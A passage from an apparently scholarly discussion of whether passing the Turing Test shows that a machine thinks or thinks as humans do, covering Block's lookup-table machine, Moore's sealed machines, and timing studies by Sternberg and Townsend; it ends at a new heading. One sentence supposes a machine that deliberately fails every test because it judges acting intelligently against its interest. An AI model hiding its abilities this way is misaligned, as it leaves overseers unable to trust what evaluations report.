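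Colby and colleagues noted much confusion about Turing's test, since some people said it proved machines could think and others said it was a good way to test a simulation. They used it to test a simulation. They also distinguished a successful imitation from an acceptable explanation, and called imitation only "a good first step" towards explanation. To explain paranoia, their model would have to predict features of it that clinicians had not yet described, or match newly discovered ones. Ideally, changes that "treated" the program would also work on patients. They thought they were some distance from meeting these standards.

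The following year's memo is less careful. In it, Colby and Hilf say that describing the mechanisms behind a successful simulation provides a theoretical explanation of the processes it simulates, without mentioning further conditions. They also call the program "a case of artificial paranoia", a phrase with the same ambiguity as "artificial intelligence". They say nothing to suggest that PARRY was really afraid of anyone, and their use of "simulation" elsewhere indicates that they meant an imitation.

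### The physical symbol system hypothesis

By the time of their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon had turned the lesson of their programs into a general law. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into larger expressions and can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression by carrying out a process that the expression designates. Every general-purpose computer closely resembles such a system. Newell and Simon hypothesized that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

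"Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything that shows general intelligence is a physical symbol system. The necessity claim could supply the step missing from Searle's marriage. If it is true, and if a machine's conversation is good enough to count as general intelligence, then we can infer without examining the machine's insides that it is a physical symbol system, as human beings are.

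But symbol systems are a very broad kind. A chess program and a payroll program can run on the same computer, and both consist of operations on symbols. Knowing that a person and a machine are both symbol systems therefore tells us little about whether they reach their answers by the same steps. The hypothesis is also stated in terms of intelligent action, not thought. Newell and Simon treat intelligent action as a form of behaviour that they say we recognise by its effects, whether or not a human performs it. To conclude that a system acting this way has a mind, we would also need the computer functionalist's claim that having a mind requires only running the right program.

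Newell and Simon also say that the hypothesis could be false. They compare it to the germ theory of disease and distinguish two kinds of evidence for it. Researchers in artificial intelligence test whether symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence by building programs that do things requiring it. Psychologists test whether they are necessary by studying whether symbol systems can explain human thinking. Newell and Simon write that experiments on people are needed to find out whether a simulation truly explains human behaviour, so even in the mid-1970s they did not think a program's success was enough. However, they repeat their 1958 argument that the lack of an equally specific rival counts in their favour.

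### Who held which claim?

These documents help to resolve a tension in Searle's account, in which researchers believe that a computer that passes the test has duplicated human cognition, yet still ask whether it runs the same program as people do. Someone who believes that minds are programs can do both, because they can take passing as proof that the computer has cognition without knowing which program people run.

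This seems to be roughly what Searle means, because he presents the researchers' question as a result of their belief that the mind is a program. But "duplicate human cognition" also suggests that the process is the same, which makes the assumption sound bolder than the research he describes.

"Tacitly" is a fair word for how the presence of cognition was assumed. The clearest case is the remark by Newell and colleagues that their mechanisms performed higher mental processes. They already described human problem solving as information processing, so at their level of description they could read the process in the program itself and had no need to call a pass conclusive proof of it. Their position differs from Searle's third reading in one respect, because they had written the program and could inspect it, while an interrogator has only the replies.

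Researchers discussed sameness of process openly rather than assuming it tacitly. Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed that their programs resembled human thinking, stated the objection to inferring this from success, and collected other evidence. Colby's group required more than imitation before calling their model an explanation. Later writers who take a pass very seriously can be just as careful. Harnad says that a system able to do everything a person can do, indistinguishably from a person, would give us "at least one viable explanation of cognition", which leaves room for others, possibly including the one that is true of humans. In his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert Epstein warns that a machine which passes "may not be thinking the way humans do", though he expects all argument about the test to end when a sceptic has to argue about it with a computer.

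Searle's further claim, that the Modified Strong reading became the most influential of the three, is harder to judge. His evidence is his recollection of the field and its textbooks. The philosopher Jean Lassègue, writing in the same collection, gives the claim some indirect support. He points out that Turing used the word "test" only three times in connection with his game, and dates the popularity of the name "Turing Test" to the mid-1970s, when mainstream cognitive science was adopting the distinction between hardware and software. That timing fits Searle's account. But the name was already in use in 1968 for Abelson's proposal, a way of checking how closely a simulation resembled the original. A psychologist could use such a test without believing that the program had a mind.

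## Can the same behaviour come from different processes?

Newell, Simon and Colby had good reason to look for evidence beyond their programs' performance. If one program can produce some behaviour, so can others, and some of them will work quite differently. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a program uses the same process as a human. To show that passing doesn't prove that a program thinks at all, we would need a process that produces the behaviour without any thinking. The best-known candidate is an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table.

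### Weak and strong equivalence

The philosopher David Buller (1993), in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, asks how cognitive scientists could choose between theories that attribute different programs to people but predict exactly the same behaviour. He begins by making the distinction between weak and strong equivalence exact. Two procedures that give the same outputs, P₁ and P₂, are strongly as well as weakly equivalent if two conditions hold in any system that can run both:

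- Every state S that the system passes through between input and output when it runs P₁ has exactly one counterpart, f(S), when it runs P₂.
- If running P₁ would take the system from state S₁ to state S₂, running P₂ would take it from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

Buller illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each of them unchanged. An observer might guess that it simply repeats its input, but when it receives 6 it returns 126. The observer then finds a rule that fits all six results:

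(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

For each of the first five inputs, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and only n remains. For 6, the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and adding 6 gives 126. The rule also predicts 727 for 7 and 2528 for 8, and the computer returns both.

Then the programmer reveals that the program ends differently. It adds 2n − n instead of n. Given 6, both the observer's rule and the program reach 120. The observer's rule then adds 6, while the program doubles 6 to get 12, subtracts 6, and adds the result to 120. The two rules are weakly equivalent but not strongly equivalent, because the observer's rule has no step that corresponds to the doubling.

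The observer made two mistakes. The guess that the computer repeats its input fails on the sixth trial. But no number of trials could expose the mistake about the last step, because 2n − n equals n for every number.

Flanagan thought we should probably accept both rules as genuine explanations of what the computer does. Buller disagrees. The two rules are equally correct as methods of calculation, but they contradict each other as hypotheses about this computer, since they imply that it passes through different states. He compares them with Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories of the planets. Both theories explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but astronomers did not conclude that they should accept both.

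Buller also does not think we can settle the matter by preferring the simpler rule. That would assume that the brain uses only efficient procedures, and reaction-time experiments on memory suggest that it does not. The simpler rule is also wrong in Flanagan's example.

Buller's point is general, though few people would call a detour as slight as 2n − n a different way of thinking. If one procedure can compute something, indefinitely many others can too, and they may differ as much as Anna's and Ben's ways of multiplying, or far more. So the right outputs never prove that a machine uses the human procedure. They may still prove that it thinks, since nothing in the example suggests that a system thinks any less because it takes the detour.

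### Experiments on a sealed machine

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Each machine has a finite number of internal states and receives one of a finite set of input symbols at each step. Its present state and the input determine its next state, and its output depends on its state. The experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs, but cannot see the states.

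Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind. For any such experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. This holds even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state.

Suppose an experimenter sends a machine a thousand inputs and records the outputs. Another machine could have one state for each step of that experiment, give the recorded output at each step, and then behave differently from the first at step 1,001. A longer experiment would reveal the difference, but a larger machine could match the longer experiment too.

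The result holds only if the number of states has no limit. Moore also proved that a finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows how many states it has and what its possible inputs and outputs are, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and no two of its states are interchangeable. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* reports that no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, although a great many can be identified.

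The condition about interchangeable states matters to whether two machines use the same process. Suppose a lamp is on whenever someone has pressed a button an even number of times. One machine could control the lamp with two states, "even" and "odd". Another could count the presses as 0, 1, 2, 3 and then restart at 0, keeping the lamp on at 0 and 2. The machines always behave the same way, so no experiment could tell them apart, however long it ran. Yet they are not strongly equivalent, because "even" would need both 0 and 2 as its counterparts. Moore's positive result avoids this problem by assuming that the machine has no such redundant states, but an interrogator in a Turing Test cannot justify that assumption.

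An interrogator cannot determine from a five-minute conversation what the machine would say in the sixth minute. Even an interrogator who knew what the machine would say in every conversation could not determine from that how its inner states are organised. Neither limit is a reason to think that a machine that passes the test lacks thought. If people are finite-state machines of this sort, the same limits apply to conversations with them.

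### Pictures or descriptions?

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether mental images are more like pictures or more like descriptions made up of statements about an object's parts. John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute. A theory of imagery has to specify both a representation and the processes that operate on it, so a theorist who changes the representation can always choose different processes that predict the same behaviour.

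Suppose someone imagines a pattern of dots on a grid and rotates it a quarter-turn anticlockwise. According to the picture theory, she turns a pattern in her head. According to the description theory, she has a list of the dots' coordinates and replaces each pair (x, y) with (−y, x), so a dot at (3, 1) moves to (−1, 3). If an experimenter asks whether the rotated pattern has a dot at a certain place, both theories predict the same answer.

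Anderson's argument works even without a convenient rule like this one. Let f be a translation that turns each picture into its own description, and let T be any change that the first theory makes to a picture. The second theory can then change a description by translating it back into a picture, applying T, and translating the result into a description. In symbols, this is f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹, read from right to left. If the second theory also translates when it takes in the stimulus and when it produces the response, the translations cancel out and the two theories predict the same behaviour. The argument requires the descriptions to preserve every distinction between pictures. Otherwise, two pictures would share a description, and there would be no way to tell which one to translate it back into.

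In replies published in 1979, Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that predicting the same answers is too low a standard for treating two theories as equivalent. A theory that imitates another by constant translation may need many more operations, which should affect how long people take, and the only reason to believe in those extra operations may be that they save the theory. One can also object that a process which translates back into pictures and then rotates them is hardly a rival to the picture theory, because it contains that theory. The coordinate rule partly answers this objection, since it gets the same result without using a picture. Anderson defended his conclusion in a response the same year.

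These replies show that psychologists may have evidence besides answers. Anderson allowed that researchers might be able to use physiological evidence to decide between the theories. But the replies offer little help to an interrogator in a Turing Test, who has almost nothing except answers. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the software's delays removed most of the information that timing might have given.

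Anderson's argument, like Flanagan's example, bears only on whether the processes are the same. Neither side in the imagery dispute doubted that the people in the experiments were thinking.

### The lookup-table machine

To show that passing a test doesn't prove cognition, a critic needs a process that produces the right behaviour but plainly isn't thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described one in the preface to *Automata Studies*, the 1956 collection that included Moore's paper. *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (Łupkowski, 2024) quotes the passage. They imagine a machine that has a response chosen in advance for every possible input and looks up each response in a kind of dictionary. With a suitable dictionary, they write, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting our usual idea of thinking.

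They add that the machine takes past inputs into account as well as the present one. It has to, because the right reply to "Why do you say that?" depends on what came before. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem noticed the same problem when he imagined a planet-sized gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers. He realised that its designer would have to record whole sequences of conversation as well as answers to single questions.

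Block gives the most detailed version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Before attacking the behaviourist view of intelligence, he tries to improve it. He removes the human judge, because a crude program may fool judges and prejudice may lead them to reject an intelligent machine. On the improved view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He chooses a capacity rather than a disposition because a paralysed or uncooperative person may be intelligent without being disposed to reply. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define "sensible" without mentioning the mind, though he doubts it.

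Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in that time, so in principle a large enough team could list them all. The team keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

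When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine then picks a string that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up. In another version, the team arranges the conversations as a branching tree and writes only one reply to each possible remark at each point.

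Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun beforehand and put it on the list. The machine resembles a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of, except that nobody hears the interrogator's questions as the person at the other end of a radio would.

Block argues that a machine could have intelligence of its own, even though people programmed it. If engineers gave it the ability to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would no more belong to them than a child's belongs to the parents who helped to develop it. In a note he adds that the lookup-table machine would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. So his objection is that the machine only finds a matching string, whatever the conversation is about, and crediting the programmers with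 the intelligence just makes this easier to notice.

Ned Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. It implies that even if two systems would behave alike in every possible situation, one could be intelligent and the other not.

Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines that humans meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds use quite different mechanisms from human ones. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. The Martians are a counterexample to the claim that passing the test proves a machine uses the same processes as people. A counterexample to the claim that passing proves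 cognition has to be mindless, as the lookup-table machine is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Block's machine does process information, though not very efficiently, and that this, together with its behaviour, might be enough to credit it with some intelligence. Block thinks its processing lacks a "richness" that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he wishes he could say more exactly what is missing. He argues that he doesn't need to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

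That comparison works only if we can judge the machine as confidently as we judge paper clips. We probably can't, since nobody has any experience of a machine like this one. Still, the machine runs the same search when it comforts a grieving interrogator as when it checks a proof, and someone who credits it with thought has to say where in that search the thinking takes place. Pointing to the quality of the conversation would only repeat the behaviourist's original claim.

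### How large would the table be?

A five-minute conversation might run to 1,500 characters, which is about what one person types in that time at 60 words a minute. Many strings of that length are gibberish. In the early 1950s, Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of English texts, and their success suggested that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss. On that estimate, the number of plausible conversations is about 2 multiplied by itself 1,500 times:

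2¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁵¹

The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would fill about 10³⁷¹ universes.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The tree version needs only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's choices multiply. If the interrogator types half of the characters, the number falls to 2⁷⁵⁰, or about 10²²⁶. But interrogators can also make typing errors or type nonsense on purpose, and there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible strings of 1,500 letters and spaces.

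Block makes his own estimate for an hour's conversation. He takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. The estimates differ so much because they are based on different assumptions about how long people talk and what they can type, but by all of them the table is far too large to exist in the universe we know.

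Block suggests ways to make the machine smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. Or the programmers could aim only to match ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored, and complain about having to take part. Such a machine might combine a modest set of stored conversations with a few tricks like ELIZA's. Block admits that these measures only postpone the point at which the table becomes too large, but he thinks they might postpone it long enough.

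### Does the table's impossibility rescue the test?

Block also has a more basic reply. His argument does not require anyone to be able to build the machine, so the size of the universe does not matter. Behaviourists were trying to say what intelligence is, and such an account has to fit every possible case. If a mindless machine with the right behaviour is even logically possible, then intelligence cannot simply be the capacity for that behaviour. This seems right as an objection to the Strong Turing Test, which relies on that account of intelligence.

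The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the problem of size when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He proposed amending the behaviourist account to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step. The lookup-table machine would not qualify under this definition, because its table grows in this way.

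Block replies that anyone who accepts the amendment also accepts his point that how a system produces its behaviour matters. He adds that the amendment is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion for long enough, a smaller version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, since our thinking may rely on methods that work only because our problems are short enough.

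The first of these points refutes behaviourism but not the Modified Strong reading. Someone who holds that reading already believes that thought is an inner process, and can accept Dennett's condition as part of what makes a process count as thought. But she still needs a way to tell from a conversation whether the machine meets that condition.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber compares the interrogator to the questioner in an interactive proof, who cannot inspect how somebody arrives at an answer but asks unpredictable questions that a cheat would almost certainly get wrong. A machine that fits inside the universe can store replies to only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. If the interrogator's remarks are unpredictable, there is a negligible chance that the machine has stored a suitable reply to every one of them. So if it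 keeps replying sensibly, it must have a more compact way of producing its replies. As with Moore's sealed machines, a limit on size lets the experimenter learn much more from behaviour.

If each character carries one bit of information, an interrogator's possible remarks of about 266 characters outnumber the atoms in the universe. A single message in Jones and Bergen's experiments could be longer than that. GPT-4.5 runs on computers that fit inside buildings, so it cannot have passed the test by looking up whole conversations.

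Shieber's proof is statistical and relies on facts about physics, so it does not show that the table is logically impossible. He thinks this makes no practical difference. According to Łupkowski, Shieber claims to have shown only that Block's argument against the test fails, not that the test is a sufficient criterion of intelligence.

Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, makes a related case in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theory studies how quickly the time or memory needed for a task grows as the task gets larger. The lookup table is an easy proof that some program could hold any conversation of a fixed length, so the interesting question is whether an efficient program could. Each extra character of conversation multiplies the memory the table needs. The time and memory needed by a practical program would have to grow much more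 slowly. Aaronson thinks this difference gives philosophers a principled objection to the table, whereas Block could only say that it lacked richness.

Compactness alone does not amount to thought. A pocket calculator can correctly add any two ten-digit numbers, about 10²⁰ different sums, using a compact method that stores none of the answers. Searle would still deny that it thinks about arithmetic, as he does of his adding machine. Perhaps holding a conversation is so much harder than addition that every compact method of doing it involves thinking. Shieber and Aaronson give some reason to take that possibility seriously, but ruling out a lookup table does not establish it.

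The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same gap in a calculation by the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler estimated that a person simulating a program that passes the Turing test by hand, with books as memory, would have to handle 100 million books in 100 seconds, which would take the output of 300 million large nuclear power stations. Even if that rules out simulation by hand, it does not rule out every other way of imitating intelligence without having it. Newell and colleagues' 1958 case against exhaustive search left a similar gap, because ruling out that method does not show which of the remaining methods a system uses.

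One of Block's own possible examples is a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in his body. It would solve the same equations over and over, so it might not need an exploding amount of memory. Block thinks this machine would only be computing the paths of particles, but he admits he has not fully argued for this, and the case is much less clear than that of the table.

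Whether the lookup table's physical impossibility saves the test therefore depends on what "conclusive" means. If a conclusive proof must hold for every logically possible machine, the table is a counterexample however large it is. If the proof must hold only for machines that could exist in our universe, the table is no longer a counterexample, but defenders of the Modified Strong reading still have to exclude every other mindless process that could pass, and so far they have excluded only the table. Even if they excluded them all, they would have proved only that a machine that passes has cognition, not that it thinks like a human, since a compact program that thinks may still think like one of Block's Martians.

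Łupkowski defends the test much as Copeland does, by arguing that Turing never proposed the definition of intelligence that Block and others attack. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing suggested the name "Grade A" for machines that passed, to avoid assuming that they could think. This is a fair defence of Turing, but the lookup table is still an objection to taking a pass as proof of thought.

Łupkowski also doubts that a complete table is possible even in theory. He and Andrzej Wiśniewski analysed a formal version of the game in which the interrogator can ask unlimited questions. If the language contains certain questions with infinitely many possible answers that no algorithm can list, any machine that follows an algorithm will eventually lose to an interrogator who is "stubborn enough". But this result requires a game with no limit, and Block's machine only has to last an hour, or another period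 the programmers choose in advance. As they recognise, the result also applies "regardless of whether the machine thinks or not", so it cannot help to distinguish a thinking machine from a table.

### Thought without behaviour

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described the opposite case in the 1960s. He imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or show it in any other involuntary way. They will still say that they are in pain if asked. Putnam then imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't say so even when asked and pretend not to know what the word "pain" means.

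These people are harder for a behaviourist to explain than the woman who silently plans her summer, because they would not describe what they feel even if asked. The behaviourist might reply that they would show their pain if they cared less about hiding it. But this reply explains pain by mentioning what they care about, which is also something in the mind.

Block traces this difficulty to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice cream cone as being disposed to take one when offered. But a person who wants a cone will not take it if she thinks it is full of axle grease, or if she would rather not owe anyone a favour. Her disposition depends on her other beliefs and desires, so behaviour alone cannot define any single belief or desire, a conclusion functionalists can accept.

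The super-spartans count against the theory behind the Strong Turing Test because they have a mental state without the behaviour that is supposed to constitute it. The example shows that something could have a mind and not reveal it, which anyone who holds the Modified Strong reading can accept. It does not show that a machine could pass the test without thinking.

One can reverse Putnam's example by imagining people who, like the writhing actor, pretend to be in pain, but do so perfectly and never stop. Block notes that this is harder to do for intelligence, because anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it, so he needed an example of a machine with no mental states at all. His example of intelligence without intelligent behaviour is simpler. A machine might be perfectly intelligent and still fail every test because its program leads it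 to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest.

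## Can timing, errors and spoken reports reveal the process?

A machine that gives the same answers as people may reach them by a different process. To find out which process people use, cognitive scientists study how long people take, which mistakes they make, and what they say while they work. This evidence can show that a theory of how people think is wrong. But a match between a person and a machine supports the claim that they share a process only if further assumptions hold, including some about hardware.

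### Looking beyond the answers

Michael Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, uses ELIZA to show why passing the Turing Test is not enough for psychologists. The program convinced some people that it was human, although its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, had only given it tricks for turning their sentences into replies. Psychologists want a theory that is strongly equivalent to the mind it describes. Dawson's standard is stricter than Buller's because he requires the same basic operations, which he calls the architecture, as well as the same procedure. To meet this standard, psychologists study what Newell and Simon called second-order effects, which are unintended features of a system's behaviour that result from how it works.

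Dawson takes his classification of this evidence from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. One kind is relative difficulty. If a model works as people do, it should perform poorly on the same problems. Dawson trained perceptrons, which are very simple neural networks, to estimate the probability of a reward from the cues they received. They did especially badly when exactly one of two cues had to be present and the reward was unlikely. People who learned the same task were also less accurate in the conditions where the networks had done badly. Dawson calls the perceptron a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. His caution is justified, because other methods of learning might also perform poorly in those conditions.

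Mistakes can give more specific evidence about the process. People who have just seen a list of letters tend to confuse letters that sound alike, which suggests that they hold the list in memory as sounds. In one experiment, people who glimpsed an E mistook it for an F or an L more often than they mistook an F or an L for an E. Dawson and a colleague explained this by supposing that people recognise a letter by collecting its lines. Someone who misses the bottom line of an E may see an F, and someone who misses the top and middle lines may see an L, but someone looking at an L would have to add lines to see an E.

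Buller objects that errors cannot decide between theories that predict exactly the same behaviour, because errors are part of behaviour. When he presented this argument, a psychologist replied that real theories never agree so completely, and he accepted this. Errors are therefore useful in practice, but less so for judging a machine that is trying to pass as human. Turing imagined a machine that gave a wrong sum on purpose, and such an error would show only that the machine was imitating people. A language model learns from text that contains people's mistakes, so it might repeat a mistake without going through the process that led people to make it.

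Psychologists can also compare intermediate steps, as Newell and Simon did with the General Problem Solver. In a later study, they gave a man the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, told him that D was 5, and asked him to find the digit that each of the other letters stood for. (The last column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.) They turned his remarks into a chart of 238 states of knowledge, inferred 14 rules from it, and wrote a program that used the rules. The program reproduced about 80 per cent of the chart. This is a close fit, but they tested the rules on the same chart they had inferred them from.

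Finally, Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) proposes a test for whether a process belongs to the mind's architecture, meaning its basic operations. The process must be "cognitively impenetrable", which means that goals, beliefs, inferences and background knowledge cannot influence it. If the process changes when people's relevant beliefs change, it is not part of the architecture.

Dawson illustrates this with an experiment on mental images. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it, and move their attention from one place on it to another. The farther apart the places were, the longer people took, as if they were scanning a real map. Liam Bannon got the same result, but suspected that people had taken the instruction to press a button "when they arrived" to mean that the journey should take time. When he asked only for the compass bearing of the second place from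 the first, distance no longer affected how long they took. So the original times probably came from people acting out their beliefs about travelling across a map, rather than from a fixed property of mental images.

### Sternberg's memory experiment

Saul Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966) is one of the best-known attempts to infer a mental process from timing. On each trial, a student saw between one and six different digits, one after another, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds later, the student was given a warning signal and a test digit. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. Eight students each completed 144 test trials and pulled the wrong lever only 1.3 per cent of the time, so Sternberg could assume that they usually remembered the series correctly.

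The average response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of digits in memory, s:

response time ≈ 397 + 38s milliseconds

A student needed about 435 milliseconds with one digit in memory and about 625 with six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind over many trials, and each extra digit again added about 38 milliseconds.

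Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. On this theory, each comparison takes 38 milliseconds. The other 397 milliseconds are the time taken by everything that does not depend on the length of the series, such as reading the test digit and pulling the lever.

He also worked out whether people stop searching when they find a match. If they did, they would make all five comparisons when the test digit was not in a series of five, but only three on average when it was, because the match is equally likely to be in any of the five positions. In general, for a series of s digits, they would make s comparisons for a "no" and (s + 1)/2 for a "yes", so the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep. But the two lines were about equally steep for series of two or more digits. Sternberg inferred that the search is exhaustive, which means that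 people go through the whole series even after finding a match.

This looks wasteful, and Buller cites it as evidence that the brain does not always use efficient procedures. But Sternberg suggested that it could be efficient if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan, because it may then be quicker to scan everything and check once at the end.

The experiment excluded several theories. If all the remembered digits were available at once, with no need to search, the length of the series should not have affected the students' times. Sternberg also considered a parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together and the person answers when the slowest one finishes. Such a search could take longer with more digits, because a larger set of comparisons is more likely to include a very slow one. But Sternberg calculated the largest increase this could cause if the comparisons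 did not affect one another, and the students' times rose by more than that.

### Townsend's parallel models

Sternberg's calculation assumed that the comparisons do not affect one another. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), James Townsend points out that this left out a vast class of parallel models, those with limited capacity, in which each comparison slows down when there are more of them. He had shown in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models can each mimic the other's relation between response time and the number of items. He and Dirk Vorberg later proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent.

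A parallel search can mimic a serial one if its comparisons share a fixed supply of processing power. Suppose one comparison using the whole supply takes 38 milliseconds. If four comparisons share the supply equally, each runs at a quarter of full speed, and all four finish after 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds, just when a serial search would finish its fourth. If the person waits for all the comparisons to finish, the times for "yes" and "no" also rise equally steeply as comparisons are added.

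Real comparisons would not all take exactly the same time, but the result survives if their times vary. Suppose that n comparisons are still running, and that each has the same small chance of finishing in the next instant, proportional to its share of the power, v/n. The rate at which some comparison finishes is then

n × (v/n) = v

This does not depend on n. When one comparison finishes, the remaining ones divide its share, so the total rate stays at v. The average wait for each finish is therefore 1/v, and s comparisons take s/v on average, which gives a straight line when plotted against s.

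Sternberg's data therefore show that adding digits uses up something limited. That could be time, if people check the digits one by one, or shared processing capacity, if they check them all at once, so the data do not prove a one-by-one search. Townsend complained in 1990 that psychologists still took a rising straight line as a sign of serial processing, some because they found serial processing simpler or more plausible. He warned that if researchers agree to describe a process "as if" it were serial, they soon come to believe that it is. Under certain conditions, though, a flat line can be strong evidence of parallel processing.

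Townsend did not think the question was hopeless. One of the better methods is to slow down two parts of a task, separately and together, and see how the delays combine. Suppose two operations each take 100 milliseconds, and the experimenter can add 50 milliseconds to either or both. If they run one after the other, slowing one adds 50 milliseconds and slowing both adds 100. If they run side by side and the person waits for both to finish, slowing one or both adds 50. If they run side by side and the person answers as soon as either finishes, slowing one adds nothing and slowing both adds 50.

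This method can distinguish between models that Sternberg's straight line could not. It too rests on an assumption, that the experimenter can slow one operation without affecting the other, and Townsend recommended using several methods with different assumptions. In 2004, he and Mario Fific applied more advanced methods of this kind to short-term memory. Fific, Van Til and colleagues report in *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology* that the two observed serial scanning in some people and parallel scanning in others. If so, there is no single human process for a machine to share, even in this small task.

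### A program has no duration

Buller asks why timing should be evidence about a program. A program specifies a sequence of steps, not how long they last. The same program may take a second on one computer and a minute on another, so a theory that describes the mind as a program does not by itself predict any response time.

Psychologists avoid this difficulty by counting the steps the theory requires for each problem and comparing the counts with people's times. The times support the theory if people take longer on the problems that require more steps. Buller argues that this comparison depends on an assumption about how the brain carries out the steps.

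A problem that takes people longer does not necessarily involve more steps, because some steps may be faster than others. Suppose people take longer over problem A than over problem B. In one theory, A takes twelve steps and B takes nine, while in a rival theory these numbers are reversed. The first theory fits the times if every step takes equally long, but the rival fits them too if the steps for B run on a faster brain process. For example, if each step takes 60 milliseconds for A and 40 for B, the rival theory's nine steps for A take 540 milliseconds and its twelve steps for B take 480.

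Buller grants that this would be an odd coincidence if A took longer every time, for everyone, but he asks what entitles us to call it a coincidence. When we do, we assume that a step of a given kind takes about the same time whenever it occurs. Under token physicalism, every step in a mental program is some brain event, but the same kind of step may be a different kind of brain event on each occasion. Buller argues that this view gives no reason to expect steady times. Type physicalism does give a reason, because it holds that each kind of step corresponds to one kind of brain state, at least within a species.

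Even type physicalism lets a theorist predict which of two problems takes longer only in some cases. If the harder problem requires every step of the easier one and some extra ones, it must take longer. Sternberg's serial theory is like this, since each digit adds one more comparison of the same kind. But if the two problems require different steps, the theorist also needs to know which brain states carry out which steps and how long those states last. Buller concludes that research on the mind's programs has to go together with research on the brain.

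Buller goes further and treats psychologists' reliance on timing as a reason to believe type physicalism, though he recognises that someone could instead conclude that this reliance is unjustified. Timing evidence may not depend on type physicalism, however. It requires only that steps of the same kind take similar times in people, which might be true even if different kinds of brain event carried them out.

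The difficulty is greater when comparing a person with a machine, because the two certainly have different hardware. *The Place of Time in Cognition* explains that Pylyshyn dealt with this by treating duration as a property of the physical system that carries out a process, not of the process itself. In his view, even if everything that could divide 256 by 16 took the same time, that time would not be part of what division is. He used response times only to choose between theories, assuming that more computation takes roughly proportionally longer.

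On this view, a machine that searched its memory at 38 milliseconds per digit would be no closer to a human than one that took 38 nanoseconds. The pattern of its times might still be informative, for instance if "yes" and "no" answers slowed equally. But the pattern has to come from the machine's own processing, not from added delays like those in Jones and Bergen's Turing Test.

### Asking people how they did it

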